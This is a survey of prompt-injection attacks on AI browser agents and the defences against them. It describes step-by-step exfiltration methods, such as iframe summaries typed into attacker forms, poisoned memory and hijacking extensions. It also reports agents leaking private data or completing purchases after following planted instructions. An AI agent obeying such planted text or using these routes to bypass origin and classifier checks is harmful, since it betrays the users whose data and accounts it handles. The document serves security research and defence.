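*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, sorts attacks by where data moves among four zones: the agent's conversation, the outside company's servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the wider internet, including the attacker's sites. Each of the agent's tools moves data between zones, and four kinds of movement are dangerous.

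| Name | What moves | What Trail of Bits made an agent do |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the conversation | State that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a website enters the conversation | Read the user's name on a site where the user was logged in |
| REV_CTX_IN | Something from the conversation changes the user's browser or accounts | Log the user in to an account that the attacker controlled |
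| CTX_OUT | Data from the conversation leaves for the internet | Open a web address that contained the user's name |

An attacker who can only inject text can still spread false information. If the agent can also send requests, the attacker can steal whatever is in the conversation, and if it can fetch private pages too, the attacker can steal from the user's accounts. In the login attack, the user is switched to the attacker's account and, if they don't notice, may later type private information into it.

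In another test, instructions in an Instagram direct message got the agent to leak contact names and pieces of other messages after the user asked for a summary. The agent could also reveal roughly where the user was by searching for nearby restaurants and passing on the city. Blocking requests to unfamiliar sites did not solve the problem, because the researchers found ways to send data out through permitted sites, including a search engine.

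Trail of Bits does not name the products it attacked because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure, so outsiders cannot check whether the vendors have since fixed the flaws. In June 2026 another security company, LayerX, named products it had attacked. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, to bypass their safeguards and leak login credentials.

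### ANGLER, an attacker that learns from near misses

A demonstration shows that an attack is possible but not how often it works. Benchmarks measure how often attacks work, but most use a fixed set, while a real attacker would revise the ones that fail. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) describes an automated attacker that revises its failed attacks.

The attacks target the nine websites of a benchmark called REEF, which imitate services such as Walmart, Slack and GitHub. Each case pairs an ordinary task with a malicious objective that the user did not ask for, such as sending a message, changing a setting or completing a purchase. REEF has 326 malicious objectives and 8,316 cases. An attack succeeds only if the website's data contains the malicious result when the run ends, so a change the agent undoes before then does not count.

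The attacker can deliver its text in five ways: by adding it to the user's own instruction, or by putting it in the page as ordinary content, a pop-up, a distracting element or an advert. The page attacks have two stages. First, a lure, such as a button or link, leads the agent to another page. Text on that page is then meant to make the agent complete the malicious objective.

ANGLER begins by trying many combinations of tasks and delivery methods. It then repeats a cycle:

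1. It picks an earlier attempt to improve. As successes accumulate, it increasingly favours near misses, in which the malicious change happened but was gone by the end of the run.
2. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, rewrites the part that seems to have failed. If the agent ignored the lure, for example, the model changes its wording or makes it more noticeable. If the agent clicked but went no further, the model changes the text on the second page.
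3. A statistical model estimates each new version's chance of success, and ANGLER runs the most promising one.
4. The result updates the estimates for the next cycle.

For page attacks, the estimate is the probability that the agent clicks the lure multiplied by the probability that it then completes the objective. A lure with a 40% chance of a click and a 30% chance of completion scores 12%. A lure with a 20% chance of a click and an 80% chance of completion scores 16%, so ANGLER ranks it higher. The method also adds some randomness so that it keeps trying versions it has little data on.

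The researchers gave ANGLER 100 attempts on each website against each of eight models. They gave the same number to a simpler attacker that chose among valid attacks at random.

| Model | Random attacker succeeded | ANGLER succeeded | Agent clicked ANGLER's lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4% | 41.2% | 74.6% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 31.7% | 37.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1% | 17.2% | 69.1% |
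| Qwen3.7-Flash | 16.4% | 17.0% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.0% | 15.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 11.6% | 14.6% | 41.1% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 8.8% | 10.1% | 50.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.9% | 9.7% | 4.1% |
| *Average* | *15.2%* | *20.4%* | *43.5%* |

The 20.4% average covers both text planted in web pages and text added to the user's instruction, so it doesn't measure how often planted text alone succeeds. Attacks through the user's instruction account for most of the successes against the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Both models almost never clicked a lure in a page, but they carried out about a third of the malicious objectives placed in the user's instruction. A model has good reason to follow its user's instructions, so these attacks are much harder to resist. However, the attacker needs some way to change what the user sends, perhaps by getting the user to paste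 in prepared text, which makes them harder to carry out.

The benefit of learning is also less certain than the averages suggest. Huang and colleagues repeated the whole test three times with Qwen3-VL, and ANGLER's success rates were 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%. The table contains the highest of the three, and the lowest is slightly below the random attacker's 11.6%. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gain of almost 16 points with GPT-4o.

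Even failed attacks disrupted the users' tasks. The agents completed 61.9% of the ordinary tasks without an attack, but only 44.4% during ANGLER's attacks. All eight models ran in the same research harness, so the results do not reflect any protection a commercial product adds around its model.

### How a page summary defeats the same-origin policy

ANGLER's agents did harm on the site that contained the planted text. An agent can also carry data from one site to another, which the same-origin policy is supposed to prevent. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study, explain this with an example in which an attacker wants to read a page from the user's bank:

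1. The user visits the attacker's page, which may look like an ordinary article.
2. The page loads the bank's page in an iframe, which the attacker's scripts cannot read.
3. The user asks the agent to summarize the page.
4. The agent reads the article, the bank's frame and a planted instruction to include the frame in the summary and enter the summary in a form. It follows the instruction.
5. The agent types the summary, including the bank details, into the form on the attacker's page.
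6. The form submits itself, and the details reach the attacker's server.

The browser doesn't block this attack because no script from the attacker's page reads the bank's frame. The agent reads it instead, since it sees the same page as the user, and then types the text into a form on the attacker's page. Browsers allow users to type into forms, and they allow a page to send the contents of its own form. The agent's resistance to prompt injection is therefore the only protection for the data.

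This version of the attack would fail against many real banks, because it works only if the bank lets other sites display its pages in a frame and the browser sends the bank's login cookie when loading the framed page. Sites that hold sensitive data usually prevent one or both. The reverse attack is more worrying. An advert in a frame on a page with private information could instruct the agent to summarize the page and enter the summary in a form inside the advert. The attacker would only need to buy advertising space on such a page.

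An instruction on one page could also make the agent act on another site where the user is logged in, for example by filling in and submitting a form to change a delivery address. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, told Forkast that AI browsers "dismantle that security boundary" in return for convenience.

### Seven browsers tested in early 2026

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products by hand in late January and early February 2026. They put small pages of harmless facts, such as which animals a person called Alice likes, on two domains. If the agent's answer mentioned an animal that appeared only inside a frame from the other domain, the agent had read across origins.

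| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Reads a typed password shown as dots | Types into a page when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | No | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse |
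| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

An attacker needs an agent that can read the other site's content and send it somewhere. Atlas in Agent Mode, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Comet could do both. The researchers completed the attack only on Atlas, where they used the outer page to steal content from the frame and vice versa.

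Roesner and Kohlbrenner's planted instructions did not work on the other three products. These products refused even when the user told the agent to do what the page said, and one cited a rule against following instructions in web content. The researchers were not trying to write sophisticated injections, so the refusals do not show how well the products would resist a determined attacker. The researchers do not expect better training alone to provide a lasting solution, and they note that OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot make a model perfectly resistant.

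Unlike the others, Claude in Chrome could run JavaScript in any page, including inside a frame from another origin. It changed a frame's background colour this way when the researchers asked it to. If an attacker could trigger the same ability with planted text, the attacker's code would have as much access to the framed page as the site that owns it.

Firefox took the most cautious approach. The user had to press a button to summarize a page, and the browser then gave the model only the outer page's text, with no sign that frames existed. A planted sentence could still distort the summary, but the model could not read private frames and had no tool to send anything. With some of the other products, the researchers could not tell whether an agent was unable to do something or had merely refused, and a better-worded injection might overcome a refusal.

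The researchers informed all the vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the paper calls thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete prompt injection attack, although the paper claims a full proof of concept on Atlas. OpenAI's decision perhaps reflects how simple the planted instructions were. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied by the time of writing.

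The paper recommends that users avoid these browsers for now. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's online summary from April is milder, advising caution in general and warning particularly about Claude in Chrome. OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas and the other products have changed, so the table describes early 2026 and is not a guide to which browser is safe today.

### SOPBench: how often data crosses over

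Wang and colleagues built SOPBench to measure how often agents carry private data between sites. In a typical run, the user asks the agent to do something on a site with private information, such as check an order's delivery address, and then, in the same conversation, to reply to a post on another site. The post contains a planted request for that address. The agent still has the address in its history, so the attacker does not need a frame. The run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the information the attacker wanted.

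The benchmark imitates ten kinds of private site, including banks, email and pharmacies, and five places where other people could read the result: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. The researchers ran each of the 50 possible pairs 100 times on three open-source systems, but only three times on Comet and Atlas, which they had to operate by hand.

Across all 50 pairs, Comet leaked the data in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on which of three models it used. Atlas, with GPT-5.5, leaked it in 66%. Google Forms was the most dangerous destination. Atlas leaked data there in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 12 of 30 on GitHub, possibly because it seems normal for a form to ask for personal details.

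These rates come from hand-written injections. For the open-source systems, the researchers also used one language model to write variations and another to score them, then developed the best ones further. The open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, leaked data to Reddit in about a fifth of runs with the hand-written text and in just over half with the optimized text. Results on saved copies of real pages were similar to those on the imitations. On the saved copies, BrowserOS leaked data in 40% to 100% of runs with hand-written injections, depending on the model and the pair of sites.

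Data can also leak between sites without an attacker. The researchers put a private page in a frame and asked BrowserOS to summarize the whole page and enter the summary in a text box. It copied private data from the frame in every run, with all three models. This is as much a weakness of the task as of the agent, since a complete summary would naturally include the frame. The researchers observed no leaks when the agent visited the two sites separately and neither contained planted text.

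### SOPGuard: labelling data by origin

SOPGuard, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, keeps a record of where the agent's data came from. Suppose the agent reads an address on the kettle shop's site and later uses it in a sentence:

```
1. "14 Mill Lane"
   origin: https://cornerkitchen.example
2. "The parcel is going to 14 Mill Lane."
   derived from: 1
   origin: https://cornerkitchen.example
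```

The second entry inherits its label from the first. If the agent combines data from several sites, the new text receives all their labels. Before the agent types text *x* into a page *w*, SOPGuard compares the set of labels *O<sub>x</sub>* with the page's origin *o*(*w*). It stops the agent and asks the user for permission if

```
O_x contains any origin other than o(w)
```

If the agent tries to post the sentence on a discussion forum, the labels don't match, so a pop-up names both sites and lets the user approve or deny the post. No pop-up appears if the agent enters the same sentence in a form on the kettle shop's site.

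Trail of Bits proposes a simpler rule based only on which origins the agent has read from during the conversation. If it has read from none, it may send requests to any origin. If it has read from one, it may send requests only to that origin, and once it has read from two or more, it may not send any. Attackers would find this rule harder to get around because it does not depend on the model's judgement. But an agent that had compared kettle prices at two shops could no longer buy from either.

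SOPGuard avoids this by having the model identify which earlier data went into each new piece of text. GPT-5.4 and o3 both scored at least 0.955 on this task with data from up to ten origins, where 1 means a perfect match with human labels. GPT-5.4 mini was less accurate, so the method may not suit small models.

When the researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, violations on the benchmark fell to zero, both with and without an attacker. The agent's results on ordinary tasks did not change significantly, but it took 2% to 6% longer, and the extra model calls cost money. The researchers then tested planted text designed to corrupt the labels by making the model treat the private data as if it came from the attacker's own page. This raised the violation rate only slightly, but they accept that stronger attacks may exist.

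The count of zero violations depends on the user's answer, because a transfer that the user approves no longer counts as a violation. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research that found people do not reliably notice or act on security warnings, and frequent prompts make this worse. SOPGuard's check also runs when the agent types text into a page. In some of Trail of Bits' attacks, the agent leaked data by opening a web address that contained it, and SOPBench does not test for this kind of leak.

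### False memories

Some assistants save past conversations and draw on them later, so a page can influence an answer long after the user has closed it. Near the end of their experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it listed seven collected from different pages and conversations. A malicious site could have added an eighth just by stating that Alice liked it. A filter that looks for planted instructions would miss such a statement, because the site would not need to give the agent any instructions.

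A more harmful version would use a fake bank page with a false telephone number. The agent might recognize the page as fraudulent but still save the number. If the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, the agent may no longer connect the saved number with the fraud. The researchers did not carry out this attack, but found that Atlas, Gemini in Chrome and Comet could all use past chats in a new tab. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes poisoned memory as one of four attacks on AI agents that separate research teams published within ten days in July 2026.

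### BragJack and malicious extensions

An attacker who can get a browser extension onto the user's computer may not have to mislead the model. In September 2026, the security company Forever Security published BragJack, a method for hijacking Claude in Chrome and the assistants in Comet, Edge and Opera Neon, along with an earlier attack on Gemini in Chrome. In all five, software inside the browser carries out commands from only one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet.

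The malicious extension changes that page and sends its own commands from there. It needs only two common permissions: to change web pages, as ad blockers do, and to change the browser's network traffic. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that Comet was the worst affected, because the extension could control the agent and read any file on the computer. In Chrome, it could not control the agent but could read files and switch on the camera and microphone.

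Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026 and Microsoft fixed the Edge one in July. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's own account. In May, according to CyberScoop, LayerX described a different flaw in Claude's extension that let any other extension, even one without special permissions, plant hidden instructions for it.

### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

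Nearly all the attacks above are demonstrations. The researchers used their own accounts or test pages, knew which product they were attacking and could keep trying until something worked. The Hacker News reports that nobody has seen BragJack's attacks in the wild, and each one requires a malicious extension already running in the victim's browser.

Real attackers have begun to plant instructions in web pages. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), the security company Zscaler reported in July 2026 that websites contained hidden instructions intended to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. The following month, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

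One large scan suggests that planted instructions are still rare, at least in HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends before the page itself. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) searched the headers of 217 million stored web responses for messages to AI agents. Such messages appeared on 7,959 sites, but only 30 of these sites had attempted an injection. A week later, Andrews's company, Signals Corps, published a scan of llms.txt files, in which websites leave information for language models. Of 113,457 sites, two had files with injection attempts.

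Neither scan covers the places where the demonstrations hid their instructions. An agent that reads the DOM or a screenshot does not normally receive the headers, although one that requests pages with its own code might. Comments, adverts and private emails could contain many more attempts, and a scan of public websites cannot reach the emails.

A count of planted instructions does not show how many agents followed them. Victims may be hard to find, because a message an agent forwarded for an attacker looks to the email provider like one the user chose to send.

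## Defences and how well they work

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a steel kettle, and a review on the shop's page ends with an instruction to paste the user's past orders into a form on another website. For this attack to succeed, the model has to follow the instruction, a detector has to miss it, a check on the agent's actions has to allow the paste, and the user has to approve it or have no chance to object. The agent also needs access to both the orders and the other site. Developers have built defences at each of these points.

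### Training the model to resist

Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain planted instructions and rewards it for refusing to follow them, even when they sound official or urgent. According to its August 2026 announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company collects attacks from automated attackers, monitoring of real use, and red-teamers, who are people hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the collection and uses it to train later models.

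Training a model to resist malicious instructions adds no delay, and the model can compare a page's instructions with the user's request. But a model that is too suspicious would fail ordinary tasks, because using a website consists largely of following instructions such as "Enter your postcode to see delivery dates".

Newer models are not always more resistant to attacks. In Anthropic's current browser test, with no other safeguards switched on, 5.9% of attack attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview and 29.7% succeeded against the later Mythos 5.

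### Probes on incoming content

A probe is a trained detector that scans content for likely prompt injections. Claude's probes scan whatever a tool returns, such as the text of a page or an email, before Claude acts on it. If a probe detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion, and checks with the user if necessary. Claude still decides what to do, so this defence can fail if the probe misses the attack or Claude doesn't follow the warning.

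Probes also take time and raise false alarms. A more sensitive probe catches more attacks but also interrupts ordinary tasks more often. With its safeguards on, Claude Opus 4.8 resisted attacks in coding slightly less well than Opus 4.7, but Anthropic considered its balance between resistance and false alarms better.

The benefit of probes varies between models. Anthropic ran an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Probes cut the share of successful attempts from 7.03% to 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5. For Mythos 5, the share barely changed (0.45% to 0.41%), and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. That rise may be chance, but the probes had no clear benefit for this model.

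### Checks on each action

An action classifier is a separate model that checks whether a proposed action fits the user's request before the action runs. In Claude in Chrome, it reviews actions such as opening a new website or typing text into a page, and blocks those that don't fit. It can also use the latest screenshot, which Anthropic may keep with its record of the check. The classifier would have a good chance of stopping the attack in the kettle review, even if the probe had missed the sentence, because buying a kettle does not involve pasting old orders into another site.

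A classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's request is much less likely to catch a harmful action that resembles the task. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Perplexity's Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation. Every step matched the user's request, so such a classifier would have had little basis for flagging the purchase.

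Anthropic calls the combination of probes and an action classifier "auto mode", and argues that an attack has to get past both layers. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, 1% would get past both. If both missed the same well-disguised attacks, as many as 10% would. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 compares the model alone with the model protected by both layers, so it does not show how much each layer contributes or how often they miss the same attacks.

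### User confirmation

A user knows better than any classifier what the task was, but must pay attention to catch a bad action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Most of the requests were probably legitimate, so the 93% is not proof of carelessness. But someone who has just approved many harmless clicks is likely to approve the next without reading it, and the Washington researchers raised the same doubt about security warnings in general.

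Users also may not know what to look for. In early 2026, Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", said it was unfair to ask people who don't program to watch for suspicious actions, VentureBeat reported.

By default, Claude in Chrome now acts without asking when its own classifier labels an action as safe, though users can switch back to approving each action. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, it still asks before certain high-risk actions, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information, and before it opens a financial site. Users may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, but they now rely on the classifier to select which actions they are asked to approve.

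### Limits on sites and data

An agent cannot leak a bank statement from a browser that isn't logged in to the bank, however persuasive the planted text is. Anthropic therefore recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. It also strongly advises against using the extension for legal documents, medical information or work accounts that contain sensitive data. Administrators can restrict Claude to a list of approved sites, and Anthropic blocks adult sites and known sources of pirated content. Of all the defences, these limits reduce the agent's usefulness the most, because they exclude many of the tasks people might want an assistant to do.

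A list of approved sites does not protect an agent from a malicious review on an approved shop. Anthropic suggests avoiding sites with content from unknown users, but that would exclude every forum and most online shops. Some limits also have technical gaps. For example, browser-use's domain limits do not cover ordinary network connections from the agent's own code.

Google's agent in Chrome hides frames whose origins are unrelated to the task. This does not hide anything an advertiser's script has written into a shop's own page. On 1,270 real web pages, Iqbal found that the browser's standard method wrongly attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. A rule that tracks data, like SOPGuard's, limits where information can go instead of which parts of a page the agent can read.

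### Anthropic's results from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published more figures on attacks against browser agents than any other large developer, but it has changed its test several times. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. In the 2026 rows, the models reasoned before each reply.

| Test | Model | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, start of the Chrome pilot | Claude | 23.6% | 11.2% |
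| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, attacks by professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
| 2026, same | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% in May, 0.08% later with auto mode |
| 2026, same | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% with auto mode |
| 2026, same | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% with auto mode |
| 2026, same | Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 0% with auto mode |

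In August 2026, Anthropic also reported an attack success rate of 0.3% for Claude Fable 5 with probes and the classifier. It checked the successful attacks by hand and described them all as low severity.

The November 2025 test used a program that tried and combined techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. The original safeguards, which had halved the attack success rate in August, lowered Opus 4.5's rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote at the time that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

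By August 2026, no attack in that test succeeded against the later models Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or classifiers, so the test could no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic replaced it with a set of 129 web environments that were more complex and had not been used in its training. Professional red-teamers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, adjusting those that failed. A program in each environment checks whether the attack achieved its aim, and each model faces ten attempts per environment.

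On the harder test, the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with its November safeguards rose from 1.4% to 16.7%. Those probes had stopped more than 80% of the otherwise successful attacks in the old test but only about 5% in the new one. They had probably learned to recognize the kinds of attack that the automated attacker used, and the red-teamers found other kinds. The 1% result therefore applies to one model and one set of attacks, and is weak evidence of how the model would fare against a more inventive attacker.

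Anthropic also replaced the model that judged whether attacks had succeeded, because the old one was no longer available. The new judging procedure produces fewer false positives, so it should lower the measured attack success rate. Anthropic also now lets Opus 4.5 reason before it replies, which may have raised the rate. Reasoning made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable on the new test (31.5% with reasoning, 17.8% without) but made little difference to most of the other models.

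The 2026 rows show progress, though the fall from 16.7% to 0% came from a combination of better models, better probes and a new classifier. The clearest evidence for the safeguards comes from Mythos 5, because attacks often succeeded against the model alone but never with auto mode on. Training is best supported by the Sonnet 5 results, since that model resisted about 99% of attempts without any safeguards.

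These safeguards are part of Anthropic's own products. VentureBeat notes that a developer who builds a browser agent on Anthropic's API gets the model without them. The "model alone" column is therefore the better guide to such an agent, unless the developer adds other defences.

### What a result of zero can prove

Auto mode stopped every attack on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, but the true success rate could still be above zero. Suppose that attacks succeed in a share *p* of all scenarios like these, and that the scenarios are independent. The chance of seeing no success in 129 of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>129</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

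```
(1 − p)^129 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023
```

If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of this size would still record no successful attacks one time in twenty. That 2.3% is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenarios, so Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios without a successful attack to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

Attempts in the same scenario are not independent, so ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios should not be treated as 1,290 separate trials, which would lower the limit to 0.23%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded in an older test by the security company Gray Swan. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success would have been 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured figures were 33.6%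 and 63%. More attempts helped the attacker a great deal, but in some scenarios every attempt apparently failed.

The 2.3% limit therefore applies to the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Opus 4.8 with auto mode had one such scenario out of 129, for which the same method gives a limit of 3.6%. The difference between one such scenario and none is too small to show that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when both use auto mode. According to Anthropic's help page, its current configuration reduces the success rate to "less than 0.08%". That figure is based on one success in 1,290 attempts with Opus 4.8 and doesn't measure how likely a new attack is to succeed.

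The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. The red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic acknowledged in May that such attacks may miss weaknesses specific to other models. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 with auto mode on might find new weaknesses. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 system card, it was still setting up a reward programme in which outsiders could attack the model directly.

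A tool can block every attack in a test and still be vulnerable to one designed for it. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude Code's auto mode, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then used an attack designed for Claude Code and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. Anthropic says the tool was working as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026).

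Taken alone, zero successful attacks in 72 scenarios gives an upper limit of 4.1% on the success rate. The firm's result and Rehberger's can both be correct, because the limit applies only to attacks like those the firm tried. Rehberger's attack did not directly tell the model to do anything harmful, so a detector that looks for planted commands had little to find.

In other ways, Anthropic's browser test is harder than real life. The company chose environments where the model always encounters the attack. Real attackers usually don't know exactly which defences they face, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch.

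### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark from the University of Utah, gives attackers that knowledge. It tests published defences with pop-ups that look like ordinary notices. One, for example, is a notice that the user's session has expired, with a "Sign in" button that leads to the attacker's page. The page's address appears only in the HTML, so a detector that works from the screenshot cannot read it. An attack succeeds if the agent downloads a file, types something into the attacker's sign-in form or grants a permission.

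The researchers first used a fixed set of pop-ups. They then gave a language model a description of the defence and had it rewrite each pop-up for up to ten rounds, with feedback on why the last version had failed. The model could change the wording and background but not the user's task or the button's destination. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded, first with the fixed pop-ups and then with the adapted ones.

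| Defence | Agent with page elements and screenshots | Agent with screenshots only |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed pop-ups only) | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| WARD-2B, a detector that reads the page and screenshot | 87.0% → 92.0% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a detector that reads the screenshot | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
| DeAction, a check on each action | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
| A warning in the agent's instructions | 93.7% → 97.4% | 97.2% → 98.7% |
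| Worked examples of how to reject attacks | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |

Adapted attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on average across 11 defences for the first agent and 10 for the second. SnapGuard seemed to work well at first, but nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity. Many test pages happened to look plain enough to trigger this check, and the attacker learned to avoid it by changing the background.

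Several of these defences had reduced attack success to almost zero on an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the malicious request. Similarly, Anthropic's probes performed well on familiar attacks but much worse on new ones after Anthropic changed its test.

The 92% comes from two agents that both used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that fell for about nine in ten of the fixed pop-ups without any defence, so it is not an estimate for commercial products. The researchers did not test Anthropic's probes or classifier, and a stronger model might detect that signing in has nothing to do with its task. However, the attacks also worked on two other open models without further changes, with average success rates between 84% and 95%, so an attacker may be able to develop an attack on one model and use it against another.

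Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the defences flagged harmless content. DeAction raised a false alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages for the agent that received page elements, and in 5 of 60 for the other. The researchers then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell to zero, but the detector flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for the first agent and 38.9% for the second, compared with 1.1% before retraining. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general, so an agent using it would often stop at a genuine cookie banner or sign-in window. The test with fixed attacks also does not show how well the retrained detector would work if the attacker adapted again.

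### What OpenAI and Google publish

Outsiders can't rank commercial browser agents using the makers' own figures. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave a single prompt injection score, for known attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 out of 1, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. This score can't be compared with Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8, because the attacks, products and scoring methods all differ.

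Google had described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection but published no success rate for attacks on it. Both companies have since released newer models.

Gray Swan's newer benchmark allows a closer comparison, although it covers coding, desktop control and other tools instead of browser products. It uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic reported a 2.0% chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts against Opus 5, and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. Opus 5's lead is too large to dismiss as chance, but the benchmark does not adapt its attacks to the model being tested.

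### Keeping untrusted text away from the model

All the detectors above can fail if the attacker finds the right wording. Another approach is to prevent the model that chooses the actions from reading untrusted text at all. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe Prudentia, an agent from Microsoft that works this way. On the kettle shop's page, its model might receive this:

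```
- text: £24.00
- button "Add to basket" [ref=e16]
- heading "Reviews"
- text: [hidden: review_1]
- text: [hidden: review_2]
```

Each piece of data is labelled trusted or untrusted, and anything made from both counts as untrusted. The harness lets the agent take an action with consequences, such as a click, only while everything the planning model has read is trusted. The planning model can put the kettle in the basket without reading either review. It can also pass text that is hidden from it to a second model, which may summarize the text but cannot take any action.

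To find the kettle with the best reviews, the model may have to open the hidden text. From then on, its context is untrusted, and the user has to approve each action with consequences. Alternatively, the user can vouch for the text when the model opens it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user then makes one decision instead of ten, but vouching for a malicious email removes the protection.

Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark that plants instructions in copies of Reddit and GitLab. The attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which never needed approval and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. But the only tasks were upvoting a post and commenting on it, which the agent could do without reading the post.

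A more varied benchmark, AgentDojo, includes tasks that depend on untrusted text, such as emails. For these, the researchers measured how many tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals from the user:

```
TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals / all tasks
```

Using OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any user approvals, compared with 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before every action with consequences. On the remaining tasks, the agent either needed the user's help or failed.

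The guarantee also depends on correct labels. In the WASP test, the researchers labelled everything users had written as untrusted, but real pages have no such labels. Iqbal cites a similar system in which one mislabelled element raised the attackers' success rate from 0% to 6%.

### Judging an action by the page element

Iqbal's own design, INTACT, lets the model read untrusted text but limits the actions that text can lead to. It records which script created or changed each element of the page and what the element can do (a link can open a page, but a paragraph can't do anything). INTACT then selects the relevant part of the page and gives the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a short log of earlier steps. The model decides whether the task needs that element and, if so, whether to click it, type into it or choose an option.

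Suppose the model reads a review that tells it to click the warranty button. While reading the review, it can act only on the review, which isn't clickable, so the harness rejects the click. When the model later reaches the warranty button, it no longer has the review's text. The harness also asks the user for approval before acting on any element that came from a third party.

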